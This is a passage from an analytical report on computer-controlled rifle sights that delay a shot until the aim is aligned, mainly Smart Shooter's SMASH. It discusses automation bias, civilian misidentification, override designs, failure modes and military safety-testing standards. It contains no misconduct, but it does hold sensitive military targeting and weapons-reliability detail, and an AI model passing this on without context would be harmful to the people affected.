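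When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision on whether to kill in 61.9%. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, only slightly better than guessing. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, most participants also deferred to the robots.

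The results are somewhat reassuring. Participants who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with, at 49 on a scale of 100 compared with 66 for those who didn't. Participants also changed their minds less often when their first answer was "civilian" than when it was "enemy". But a soldier looking at a distant figure through a rifle sight is likely to be unsure too.

It is uncertain how far this applies to SMASH, because the robot was presented as able to identify enemies and the sight is not. But the X4's brochure calls the step before the lock "suggest", and a tired soldier might take this to mean that the sight is suggesting an enemy. He might also come to feel that the computer has approved the target when it releases the shot. Neither Holbrook and colleagues nor Gardony and colleagues tested these possibilities, so a buyer would need to test them with the actual sight.

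*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, uses a design that would suit such a test. Participants identify ten aircraft. After each first answer, most receive a right or wrong recommendation, given with high or low confidence, from what they believe is either an AI or a human analyst. They can then keep or change their answer. Because the first answer comes before any advice, researchers can separate a participant's own mistakes from those the advice adds.

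*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a way to keep checking operators after training. Organisers deliberately put errors into an AI system's output and see who reports them. If many operators miss the same error, the organisation changes its procedures instead of blaming individuals. The paper's military example concerns command-and-control operators, but an instructor could do the same in a rifle simulator by placing boxes around civilians and counting how many soldiers lock on.

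In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had marked the plane with the icon of a fighter jet, and that deference to the machine was a primary cause of the shootdown. The crew fired even though they had data that contradicted the icon, including the aircraft's size. They could have used that data to correct the error, as a soldier could look again at the person inside a sight's box.

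### How much civilian harm comes from misidentification

Most of the evidence from real wars concerns air strikes. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, examine the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They list five targeting errors: misidentification, failing to detect civilians, secondary explosions, civilians entering the area after the weapon's release, and wrongly weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Better aim would correct none of these errors, and a soldier with an interlock sight can make several of them.

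In a missile strike in Kabul in August 2021, for example, US forces meant to kill a member of the Islamic State's Afghan branch who they thought was driving a car with explosives. They killed ten civilians instead, including the aid worker who was driving and seven children from his family. The missile evidently hit the car its operators had chosen, and the mistake was choosing it.

Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, which is evidence that choosing targets carefully need not make missions less successful.

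A figure like this can help to estimate whether m is larger than s. If h is the share of wrongful hits that come from misidentification, the first formula gives:

m ÷ s = h × (1 − p) ÷ ((1 − h) × p)

When h is one half, the ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p, which is 4 at a hit probability of 20%, as in the worked example. So if a unit misses with most of its shots and half of its wrongful hits come from misidentification, its m is larger than its s, and a more accurate sight would increase its wrongful hits per shot.

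The figure for Afghanistan should not go directly into this formula, because it counts incidents instead of people hit and does not separate out rifle fire, which does much less damage than a bomb when it misses. But an army could apply the formula to its own records of rifle shootings if investigators noted whether each bullet struck the person the soldier aimed at. Without that information, nobody can tell from accident records whether the sight is likely to help.

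### Friendly drones and birds

The interlock's benefits usually outweigh its risks when the target is a drone. If a soldier locks onto a bird or a friendly drone by mistake, the hit rarely harms a person directly. Most of the danger to people comes from bullets that miss or keep going after a hit, and a higher hit probability means fewer misses.

Shooting down a friendly drone by mistake still matters, because a patrol may be relying on it to keep watch, or it may be carrying explosives that would fall with it. A painted marking or coloured tape will not show the soldier which side a quadcopter belongs to, because the quadcopter in the earlier example is less than nine pixels wide at 150 metres.

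Soldiers therefore need to learn whose drone it is from another source before it comes into range. At an illustrative 15 metres per second, an approaching drone covers the X4's advertised 250 metres in about 17 seconds and the SMASH 3000's 100 metres in less than seven. That leaves little time to ask over the radio. A unit can reserve certain heights, routes or times for its own drones and brief every soldier who has a sight. It should also decide beforehand what a soldier may do when an unknown drone dives at him from a reserved route.

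Birds can resemble drones in apparent size and movement. A gull with a wingspan of 1.4 metres at 600 metres looks as wide as a 35-centimetre quadcopter at 150 metres. A soaring bird may also rock much like the fixed-wing drones whose movement triggers the British sight's box. Shooting at a gull wastes ammunition, reveals the soldier's position and sends bullets over whatever lies beyond. It also keeps the soldier occupied if a real drone arrives. Trials should therefore include birds, and testers should count how often the sight puts a box around one and how often soldiers lock onto it.

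### Hostages

Smart Shooter promises police buyers that SMASH will stop criminals and terrorists from hiding behind hostages. It says a shooter who pulls the trigger has the "reassurance" that the rifle will fire only at the right moment.

The formula partly supports the company. In a hostage scene, a miss is very likely to hit a hostage, so s is high. Police who have watched the building for hours may know who the hostage-taker is, so m may be low. If, for illustration, s is 30% and m is 5%, raising the hit probability from 60% to 90% halves the chance of a wrongful hit, from 15% to 7.5%.

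But the interlock cannot remove scatter that the sight does not measure. Suppose the hostage's head begins 5 centimetres to the side of the aim point. If the unmeasured scatter has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, about one shot in 160 lands at least that far towards the hostage. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, about one in six does. A police force should know the size of this scatter for its own rifles, ammunition and distances before it accepts the maker's reassurance.

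A person holding a hostage as a shield is also difficult to lock onto. Two bodies pressed together can form a single outline, and its centre may lie on the hostage. If it does, and the sight moves the lock point to the centre as Ehrlich's patent describes, the shooter has to notice and shift it, then watch in case the lock jumps by itself when the two people move.

The shooter may also misidentify the target. Hostage-takers can swap clothes with their captives or force them to hold weapons, so someone who appears to be the captor seen earlier may be a captive. Ehrlich's patent includes an option to send a picture of the detected person to a commander, who could reply with information or an order. This could give the shooter a valuable second opinion. The patent also claims a device that transmits a locked target's location to another shooter's sight, which could lead a second officer to repeat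 the first one's mistake.

The most troubling part of Smart Shooter's claim is the word "reassurance". In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people deciding under uncertainty gave up correct judgements because a machine disagreed. A police marksman who feels reassured may look less carefully at the person in the box, and the computer's timing of the shot does not show who that person is.

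## Firing without a lock: overrides, faults and lost time

A police marksman at a siege may have hours to study the person in the box, but a soldier who turns a corner and meets a gunman may have one second. If the soldier holds down the trigger for that second while the rifle is still waiting for alignment, the result is a false block, which can get the soldier killed even if the sight works as its maker intended.

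### Shots that cannot wait

False blocks are most likely in these situations:

- A gunman appears a few metres away. The soldier can hit him at that distance without help, so locking and aligning only waste time.
- The soldier needs to aim suppressive fire at a window or a hedge, where there is no object to lock.
- The enemy shows only his face and rifle above a wall. The sight may not box him at all, or may cancel the lock each time he ducks.
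- Several people attack at once, and the soldier has to lock each of them. If every lock and shot takes 1.7 seconds (an illustrative figure), three take 5.1 seconds, and the third attacker can shoot back in the meantime.
- A drone is only seconds away.

Each condition a designer adds to an interlock creates another way to block a needed shot. Portnoi and Shen (2014), in *Wireless-Delimited Secure Zones with Encrypted Attribute-Based Broadcast for Safe Firearms*, sketched a gun that could lock itself when its sensors detected signs of trouble, including screams, shouted commands and excessive shaking. Their design is only a concept, and they intended it for civilian guns. All these signs are normal in a firefight, so such a gun might lock when a soldier needed it.

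### Three seconds to stop a drone

Suppose a soldier notices a drone 60 metres away that is flying straight at him at 20 metres per second. It will reach him in 3 seconds. The table shows how he might spend that time. The 0.9-second wait for alignment is the mean for the larger window in the hit-window example. The other times are assumptions, which a unit should replace with measurements of its own soldiers.

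| Step | With a lock | With the red dot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the drone and decide to shoot | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Raise the rifle and find the drone in the sight | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Press the lock button, check the box and let go | 0.6 s | none |
| Press the trigger | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Wait for alignment | 0.9 s | none |
| Time of first shot | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Distance of the drone at that moment | 0 m | 30 m |

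With a lock, the average first shot comes as the drone arrives. The wait may be shorter in practice, because barrel wobble causes a smaller miss at close range, although fear makes the wobble worse. Even with no wait, the soldier would fire when the drone was only 18 metres away.

He also needs the sight less at this distance. If the wobble in the hit-window example was measured on a drone 150 metres away, the same soldier firing at a random moment would hit a drone at 30 metres with about 96% of his shots. If fear tripled the wobble, he would still hit with about a third of his shots, and his chances would improve as the drone came closer. These figures assume that the drone flies straight at him. If it weaves, he has to aim ahead of it, and the computer helps him more.

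An explosive drone can still kill if it goes off a few metres away. If the wait is average, the soldier has to notice the drone at 70 metres to fire while it is at least 10 metres away. About one wait in twenty lasts longer than 2.5 seconds, and to allow for that he has to notice the drone at just over 100 metres, the maker's advertised limit for the SMASH 3000 against drones. Some drones are faster. In *SMASH2000*, an enthusiastic article, the army veteran Gramegna (2026) imagines one approaching at 60 miles per hour (27 metres per second), which would get from 70 metres to 10 in 2.2 seconds.

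Real waits may be much longer than these. The US War Department's *Drone Busting*, an official article about the military's joint counter-drone school in Oklahoma, quotes the instructor Paul Bliefernich as saying that a shot can take from a few seconds to two minutes. He doesn't say how often it takes that long, and his students are beginners who mostly shoot at balloons tied to drones. But another soldier makes their task easier by first jamming the drone's radio link, which leaves it hovering. A drone approaching at 20 metres per second would cover 2.4 kilometres in two minutes. Jamming cannot be relied on to stop every drone, because Russian drone teams in eastern Ukraine change radio frequencies every few days, which Gramegna reports makes some jammers unreliable.

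Rules of use should therefore set a minimum distance for trying to lock an approaching drone. That distance depends on whether the soldier is already aiming. With the rifle up and the drone in view, he needs only 1.7 seconds to lock and fire, during which the drone covers 34 metres. If his rifle is slung, he may need more than the 3 seconds in the table.

A unit could also use a different weapon for the last few metres. Soldier Systems Daily reports that US Army shooters fired four types of shotgun ammunition at small drones at Fort Benning on 22 September 2026. A shotgun's spread of pellets makes up for some of the aiming error, and the soldier can fire it without a lock.

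### Four ways around the interlock

Most interlock sights let the soldier fire without waiting for the computer. The designs differ in how long this takes, how easily the soldier can do it by mistake and how much protection it leaves for bystanders.

| Design | Speed | Risk of accidental use | Protection for bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock off until the soldier requests a lock | No delay if he has not locked | High: he only has to forget the lock | Only for shots with a lock |
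| Switch to free fire | Time to find and press the switch | Depends on its position, and the effect lasts until he switches back | None while free fire is on |
| Heavier trigger pull | Almost no delay | High when he is frightened | Partial: stops light pulls only |
| Advisory mode | No delay | None, because nothing blocks the shot | Only if he heeds the warning |

SMASH uses the first of these designs. Scott Thompson of Smart Shooter says that the SMASH 2000L works as an ordinary red dot sight until the shooter chooses to use fire control (Schogol, 2025, *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones*). This suits a patrol that might meet a gunman at any corner, because the rifle stays ready for a normal shot. But if a closer threat appears after the soldier has locked a distant target, he needs a quick way to drop the lock. An approving officer should time this with the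 soldier wearing gloves and holding the rifle at his shoulder.

Thompson also says that shooters can unlock the system to fire at will, which is the second design. Army Times reports the company's claim that an earlier model returns to free fire at the click of a button. A soldier can press one button quickly, but he has to find it first, and he may forget to switch back. If he then fires at a target beside a crowd, he no longer has the protection that he and his commander expect.

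TrackingPoint added a free-fire mode to its semi-automatic carbines. The shooter tags the target once, and the rifle then fires whenever he pulls the trigger. Waiting for alignment suited a slow bolt-action hunting rifle, but Slashdot called it "less than ideal" for a carbine that its owner might fire while standing or from the hip.

A third approach is to make the trigger harder to pull when the aim is bad. *System and method of controlling discharge of a firearm* (2017), a TrackingPoint patent, describes a trigger that normally needs about 2 pounds of force (0.9 kilograms), but about 8 pounds (3.6 kilograms) when the shooter has tagged a target and the aim is off. Pulling harder than that fires the rifle anyway. This is the most natural override in an emergency because the shooter doesn't have to remember a button or move a finger to reach it.

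It is also the easiest to use by accident. US federal specifications for police pistols, discussed below, allow an ordinary trigger pull of between 4.5 and 8 pounds. At the upper end of that range, an officer pulls as hard for every shot as the patent's shooter must pull to override the interlock. A frightened soldier who clenches his hand could pull that hard without noticing, just when his aim is likely to be worst. A buyer should measure how hard soldiers pull when firing under stress before accepting any figure for the heavier trigger pull.

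The fourth design, an advisory sight, never blocks the shot. It would show the soldier when the computer predicts a hit and leave him to fire. Portnoi and Shen gave their gun a similar advisory mode, which warns the user with a light or a vibration, along with a full lock that can also prevent firing and an off setting in which the gun works mechanically. Like a display-only sight, an advisory sight could not cause a false block, but it would lose much of the benefit of automatic timing. If the soldier takes 0.2 seconds to respond to the signal and his barrel wobbles 1.5 times a second, the barrel moves through nearly a third of a cycle before the shot and may have left the hit window. Shooters in the US Army's White Feather trials had a similar problem when they tried to bring two moving marks together by hand. An advisory sight may still help by discouraging shots at targets that are out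 of reach.

### When the battery dies or the software crashes

An override helps only if it still works when the sight is broken. The *fault state* is the state the trigger is left in after a failure, when the rifle may either fire normally or stay blocked. The term "fail-safe", which engineers often use, is ambiguous here because a blocked rifle is safer for a bystander, while one that fires is safer for a soldier under attack.

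How these systems fail often depends on which part needs electricity. *System and method of controlling discharge of a firearm* describes versions that would probably fail in opposite ways. In one, the computer activates an electric plunger to make the trigger heavy, so a dead battery should leave the normal light pull. In another, an electric current sets off the cartridge, so a dead battery would stop the rifle from firing at all. The patent doesn't discuss either failure. A buyer who asks only whether a sight "uses the TrackingPoint principle" won't learn which way it would fail.

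Smart Shooter advertises 72 hours of use or up to 3,600 assisted shots per charge for the SMASH 3000, but it also does not explain in its brochure what the trigger does when the charge runs out. According to the company's 2024 brochure, the blocking mechanism is in a replacement grip, separate from the sight, so taking a broken sight off the rifle does not remove the mechanism. The company should state in writing what the grip does when the sight is missing or the connection between them fails.

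Software can also freeze while the battery is full. According to the War Department, the computer sends the grip a command that lets the soldier complete the trigger pull when it predicts a hit. If the computer freezes after the soldier has locked a target, that command may never come. The free-fire button may not work either if the same computer has to read it. An override should therefore work without the computer. The mechanism could also have a separate timer that frees the trigger when the computer stops sending regular signals.

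If the part that blocks the trigger sticks closed, an electronic timer can't release it. The soldier then needs a mechanical override, such as a heavier pull, or a second weapon. The part may also stick open, so that the rifle fires whenever the soldier presses the trigger, although the display still shows a lock and an aim mark. Soldiers may not notice this fault in ordinary use because the rifle still fires. An armourer can detect it by regularly checking, with the rifle unloaded, that the mechanism holds the trigger when the aim is off.

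Freeing the trigger after a fault can fire the rifle by accident, because the soldier is already pressing the trigger while he waits for alignment. If a dying battery suddenly removes the block, the rifle fires wherever the barrel is pointing. The same could happen with the heavier trigger if the resistance dropped from 8 pounds to 2 while the soldier was pulling with 3. A safer mechanism would keep blocking until he let go, then allow a normal shot on the next press. Testers should switch off the power while someone holds the trigger and see whether the rifle fires.

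### A precedent from police pistols

The US government has faced a similar choice with "smart guns", pistols that only authorised people can fire. The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) sets out what federal agencies would want from such a pistol. Firearms experts from agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard drew it up. It requires that a malfunctioning security device "shall default to a state to allow the pistol to fire". It also recommends, but does not require, that an officer be able to reset or disengage a faulty device quickly and easily.

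Other requirements follow the same reasoning. The device must not add to the time an officer needs to grasp, draw and fire the pistol. If radio interference could affect it, it must detect attempts to block the authorisation and still let the officer fire. It must give a discreet warning of low power early enough for the officer to act safely, and its batteries must be replaceable. The pistol as a whole may malfunction no more than once in 2,000 rounds.

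The working group accepted that a thief might get a working pistol by breaking the security device, even though the device exists to prevent that. It evidently considered this less serious than an officer's pistol failing to fire. GunsAmerica's *Feds Release ‘Smart Gun’ Requirements Outline*, an article on a gun trade site, treats the demand for an override as an admission that the technology could be a liability if something went wrong.

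The precedent only partly applies to rifle sights. A smart gun checks who is holding it, usually before any danger arises, and an authorised officer should never notice the check. An interlock sight deliberately delays the shot until the barrel is aligned, so it could not meet the requirement to add no time, although a sight that leaves the interlock off until the soldier asks for a lock could meet it for ordinary shots. The pistol is also an officer's last means of defence, whereas a soldier in a squad may have others beside him who can fire. The document is only a baseline for manufacturers and does not oblige any agency to buy anything. Still, its rule on malfunction is a sensible starting point for any rifle carried for self-defence, provided that a fault cannot fire a shot while the soldier holds the trigger.

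### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* means believing the interlock is on when it is off, or the reverse. Soldiers can easily make both mistakes with a sight that switches from a plain red dot to fire control at the press of a button.

A soldier who wrongly believes that the interlock is on may press the trigger early, expecting the shot to be delayed. The rifle fires at once, while he is still swinging the barrel towards the target and perhaps past another soldier. Practice with the interlock can encourage this mistake, because soldiers who normally learn to keep their finger off the trigger until they are ready to fire learn instead to press it first and aim afterwards. After hundreds of assisted shots, pressing early may feel harmless.

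If a soldier wrongly believes the interlock is off and the rifle doesn't fire when he presses the trigger, he may think it has jammed. The usual drill for a jam is to work the action and try again, which ejects a good cartridge, takes the rifle off the target and leaves the interlock on.

The sight also has separate modes for ground targets and drones. Thompson told Schogol that double-clicking a button on top of the SMASH 2000L switches it to drone mode. A hurried soldier could click once instead of twice, or forget that someone else had changed the mode. The sight might then fail to box the drone, or box something he did not expect.

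The National Institute of Justice tried to prevent part of this problem by requiring the trigger to have a single, consistent mode of operation. A rifle with an interlock cannot fully meet that rule because its trigger has to behave in two ways. The display should therefore show whether the interlock is on, in the place where the soldier is already looking. The marks for on and off should differ in shape as well as colour, since a difference in colour alone may be hard to see against a bright sky.

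Training has to cover the change between modes as well as shooting in each. The school in Oklahoma already has a virtual-reality lab where students use the sight before they fire live rounds. An instructor there could switch the mode without warning, cut the power during a lock or send a gunman round a corner while the student was tracking a drone, then record how long the student took to fire and whether any shot went off early. One drill could deal with every cause of a blocked trigger. The soldier would let go of the trigger, switch to free fire and press again, and would treat the rifle as jammed only if it still did not fire. Letting go first also prevents the switch from releasing a shot before the soldier is ready.

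In every mode, soldiers should follow the ordinary rule on muzzle direction and never press the trigger while the barrel points at someone they do not intend to shoot. A soldier who mistakes the mode is then much less likely to kill a comrade. With a lock, this means bringing the rifle close to the aim mark before pressing the trigger, even though the interlock lets them press earlier.

### How easy an override should be

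The argument for always letting a soldier fire is that he can see dangers the computer does not look for, may die because of its mistakes, and faces an enemy whose rifle has no interlock. Portnoi and Shen acknowledged the last problem. They wrote that guns which lock themselves should ideally not exist alongside guns which do not, because those without locks have an unfair advantage. An army cannot arrange that in war. Portnoi and Shen also answered the worry that electronics add new ways to fail by pointing out that aircraft and cars depend on electronics and have become safer. But a car whose anti-lock system fails still has brakes, which supports the case for a rifle that still fires when its electronics fail.

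The opposing argument is that an easy override undermines the safeguard. Army Times quotes a company representative's promise that "if you're not on target, you won't be able to fire", but the same article describes a button that turns this restriction off. A soldier is most likely to press it when he is frightened and aiming badly, which is when bystanders most need the interlock. He gets a faster shot, but if he misses, he may hit someone else.

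A few free-fire engagements can undo much of the interlock's benefit. Suppose a soldier fires one shot with a lock in eight engagements out of ten, and in the other two he switches to free fire and shoots ten rounds each time. At the hit rates from the earlier example (43% with the larger window and 12% without an interlock), those two engagements account for about four fifths of his misses. An army that advertises its interlock as protection for civilians should therefore report how many rounds its soldiers shoot in free fire.

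The two risks can be roughly compared using the same hit rates, at which each unnecessary free-fire shot raises the chance of a miss by 31 percentage points. If 0.5% of misses hit a bystander, about 650 such shots would cause one extra bystander hit. If one false block in ten leads to a soldier's death, and a wounded bystander counts the same as a dead soldier, then one false block does as much expected harm as about 65 unnecessary free-fire shots. In a crowd, where 5% of misses might hit someone, that number falls to six or seven. All these figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a quick override is easy to justify on open ground and much harder in a crowded street.

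The right override also depends on what the army uses the interlock for. If it is only an aid to hitting drones, soldiers have good reason to use it when it helps, and a quick override does little harm. If a commander allows shots near civilians only because the interlock reduces stray bullets, switching it off removes the reason for the permission. The rules can then forbid free fire near civilians except in immediate self-defence, while leaving it mechanically possible. The override should still require a deliberate act that soldiers cannot easily confuse with an ordinary trigger press. A separate switch within reach of the firing hand does this better than a heavier trigger pull.

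## Testing the sight before it is issued

Before soldiers depend on a sight, an army should find out how often it releases a shot at the wrong person and how often it blocks a needed shot. The approval procedure starts by listing the hazards and rating how severe and likely each one is. The army then sets separate limits for false releases and false blocks and tests the sight against them. It restricts the sight's use where evidence is limited and tests again after each software change. Lawyers review new weapons separately and will need the test results.

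### Listing and rating the hazards

The US Department of Defense sets out a standard method for the first two steps in *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It requires a programme to record its hazards, rate them, choose measures against them and check that the measures work. A designated authority must then accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. A representative of the future users must also formally agree if the risk is in either of the two highest grades.

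GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the most current version of the standard. A 2024 briefing from a National Defense Industrial Association conference identified 62 gaps in the standard and outlined plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F, subject to Pentagon approval.

The 2012 text defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage. An analyst who took this literally could leave out the death of a farmer whom a soldier mistakes for a fighter, and that of a soldier whom an enemy kills while the sight is blocking his rifle, because both killings are intentional. Change 1 adds a definition of civilian harm that includes civilian deaths from military operations, which covers the farmer (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). Hales lists no similar addition for the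 soldier, so the buyer should explicitly include false blocks in the hazard list.

Any hazard that could kill someone belongs in the worst of four severity categories, Catastrophic. The grade of risk then depends on likelihood:

| Likelihood | For one item | For the whole fleet | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuous | High |
| Probable | Several times | Frequent | High |
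| Occasional | Likely at some time | Several times | High |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious |
| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Medium |

"Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A 2005 briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association on the previous edition traces that number to munitions work, where it seemed "unapproachable". The briefing defines "remote" as a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand for each item.

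### How much the software controls

Engineers can use records of similar springs to estimate how often a spring will break. They have no such records for a new piece of software, so MIL-STD-882E also grades software by how much control it has over the hazard. The more control it has, the more of it engineers must examine.

| Category | Role of the software | Analysis required if a failure could kill |
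|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hazard, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hazard, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
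| 4. Influential | Supplies information for the operator's decisions | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard | None |

Categories 1 to 4 also require safety testing.

The sight fits category 1, although a maker could argue for category 3 because the soldier has to press the trigger. The soldier presses it before the computer releases the shot, and so cannot check that particular release. If the lock jumps to a passer-by who is already under the aim mark, a sight running at 30 frames a second could fire about 0.03 seconds later, before anyone could let go of the trigger. Category 2 might fit if the sight always paused after a jump, but the required analysis would be the same.

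The choice between categories 2 and 3 matters more, because category 3 requires no analysis of the code. Smart Shooter's tracking algorithms are proprietary, so a buyer who wants independent engineers to read them must require that in the contract. If nobody completes the analysis for category 1 or 2, the programme has to record the software's contribution to a lethal hazard as a High risk. The manager must pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

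### A false release and a false block, worked through

Suppose an army buys 10,000 sights, and each is used for an average of five locked shots at people during its service life. Suppose also that in one of every 10,000 such shots, the lock jumps to a passer-by and the bullet kills them. The figures in this example are illustrative.

deaths per sight = 5 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 2,000

deaths across the fleet = 10,000 × 1/2,000 = 5

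This hazard is Remote for one sight, and the risk is Serious. Across the fleet, five deaths fit the description "several times", which makes the hazard Occasional and the risk High. In a large fleet, the two descriptions can differ by a whole level, although the standard's table treats them as equivalent. An approving officer should ask for the fleet figure, because it shows how many deaths the army is accepting.

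The standard ranks the ways the army can reduce this risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by engineered safeguards, warnings and training. It advises against relying on training alone when a hazard could kill, so telling soldiers to let go when someone walks past the target is not enough. If the maker instead programs the sight to cancel the lock whenever two people cross, and this prevents nine out of ten of these deaths, the expected number falls from 5 to 0.5.

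The new safeguard also blocks some shots that soldiers need. Suppose that during each sight's service life, the soldier using it faces one sudden close threat while a lock is on. Before the change, the interlock withheld the shot in one in 50 of these cases, and one in ten of those false blocks led to the soldier's death.

deaths across the fleet = 10,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 20

This risk is High for both the single sight and the fleet. If the safeguard raises the rate of false blocks to one in 40, it saves an expected 4.5 passers-by, but expected deaths among soldiers rise from 20 to 25. An override that works in three out of four of these emergencies would reduce the soldiers' deaths to about six. If soldiers used it only in such emergencies, it would keep most of the protection for passers-by.

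### Separate limits

A single limit on "errors" would hide this trade-off. A maker could meet the limit by making the sight withhold fire more often, since a sight that never allows a shot has no false releases.

The army also has to define the failures precisely enough for two testers to count them the same way. A false block might mean that the rifle does not fire within one second of the soldier pressing the trigger at a target he was entitled to shoot. False releases need one limit for ordinary misses, which should vary with range and target size, and a much stricter one for shots at something the soldier did not choose. In the hit-window example, about 40% of shots missed with the smaller window even when everything worked, but a sight that fired at the wrong person that often would be unusable.

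### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a sight fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. The next table applies this limit to the 50,000 locked shots that the example fleet fires at people.

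| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as | Deaths this would mean across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

A week on a range with 300 successful shots can easily miss a rare but deadly fault. A longer test may fail even a good sight. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 has only about a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The test plan should therefore specify beforehand what happens after one failure. With one failure in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the army needs about 47,000 trials to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the maker changes the software to fix the fault, the count starts again.

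The trials also have to be independent. Playing the same video to the same software 30,000 times gives little more information than playing it once. Testers need to vary the people in view, their clothing, the distance, the light and the background, and they need many different soldiers to use the sight.

Testers can save effort by concentrating on the scenes where the sight is most likely to fail. Suppose the lock jumps only when people cross, and people cross in one locked shot in ten. A limit of one failure in 10,000 for all shots then allows one failure in 1,000 crossings, and 3,000 crossings without a failure would support the claim that the sight meets that limit. This works only if the testers are right about where the failures occur, so they should still include some ordinary scenes.

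Detecting common failures takes far fewer trials than detecting rare ones. If 59 shots in a row hit, the true hit probability is very likely above 95%, because at 95% the chance of 59 straight hits is only about 5% (0.95⁵⁹). If one shot misses, reaching the same conclusion takes 93 shots in total. The conclusion applies only to the range, target and conditions of the test.

### What the advertised figures measure

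Published results could shorten this work if they came with hit counts and a method. The best-known claims about SMASH have neither.

The phrase "guaranteed hit" comes from a sales demonstration. At a range day during the SHOT Show, a firearms trade fair, Devin Schweiss of Smart Shooter said that the grip lets the weapon fire "only when it's a guaranteed hit". *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) quotes this explanation of how the sight works but gives no test result. The phrase later appeared in headlines such as Task & Purpose's *The Army is officially adopting a 'guaranteed hit' smart scope*.

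The figure of 95% has two meanings. Gramegna reports it as the hit rate that Smart Shooter claims, including for exhausted or stressed shooters. DroneXL (2026) gives it as a threshold that the algorithm's estimated chance of a hit must exceed before the rifle can fire. The hit rate and the threshold agree only if the computer's estimates are accurate. If the computer leaves out a crosswind, it may calculate a 95% chance of a hit when the real chance is half that.

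A true 95% threshold would also limit the range. For the target in the hit-window example, which has a radius of 15 centimetres, the total scatter would have to stay below about 6 centimetres. The scatter that the sight could not detect was 10 centimetres. If that figure was for 150 metres and the scatter shrinks in proportion to distance, the sight would have to withhold fire beyond about 90 metres even when the rifle was perfectly aimed. A buyer should ask what the sight does when the estimated chance of a hit never reaches 95%.

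Gramegna also reports the Israeli military's statement that SMASH quadrupled soldiers' chances of hitting. This is more plausible than a guarantee, but the resulting hit rate depends on the original one. A fourfold gain could be from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%. In the hit-window example, the interlock raised the hit probability from 12% to between 43% and 59%, a gain of roughly three and a half to five times. A sight could therefore quadruple the hit rate and still miss with about half its shots.

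| Claim | Who measured it | Targets and range | Is the method public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed hit" | Nobody named; a company representative said it | Not given | No |
| 95% hit rate | Smart Shooter claims it; tester not named | Not given | No |
| Release only above 95% | The sight's own computer calculates it | Not given | No |
| Fourfold gain | The Israeli military reported it | Soldiers in Gaza; targets and range not given | No |

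### What military trials have published

Armed forces have tested SMASH for years, but public accounts describe the tests in far more detail than the results. Defense Advancement's *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* gives the most information about test design. The testers placed fixed, pop-up and moving targets at distances from 25 to 400 metres. These conditions are sensible for ground targets, and a comparison with ordinary sights on the same course would be valuable. No hit rates from the test appear to be public.

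Project Flytrap, a multinational counter-drone exercise, took place in Germany in 2025. On 6 June a soldier of the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment used a SMASH 2000L on an M4A1 carbine to target drones, according to Fox News' *U.S. Army deploys cutting-edge $13M smart rifle scopes*. The article does not give the number of shots or hits, the distance or the drones' speed. The Army had awarded its $13 million contract the month before, so it cannot have based that purchase on this demonstration.

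The US Marine Corps has a longer record with the sight. According to Task & Purpose, it planned to receive several SMASH 2000 systems for testing in autumn 2021. A marksmanship instructor fired the 2000L at Yorktown, Virginia, in September 2023, and in July 2025 the Corps told Schogol that it would issue the sight. Naval Technology reports that a later order followed extensive "hands-on" evaluation. Marines from an air defence battalion then fired the sight at moving drones in North Carolina, as photographs in *2nd LAAD SMASH 2000L fire control system live-fire training* (Kulczewski, 2025) show. None of these accounts includes a score. *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles with anti-drone smart scope* (Schogol, 2026) reports that the Corps declined to give specific information about the sight and said it preferred to focus on capabilities.

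Other countries' results are just as scarce. The Israeli military tested SMASH with infantry and special forces before approving it, according to StrategyPage's *AI Gun Sights* (2026). Australia's evaluation includes sharing target data between soldiers. Neither Australia nor Britain appears to have published hit rates, and no German evaluation with figures appears to be public.

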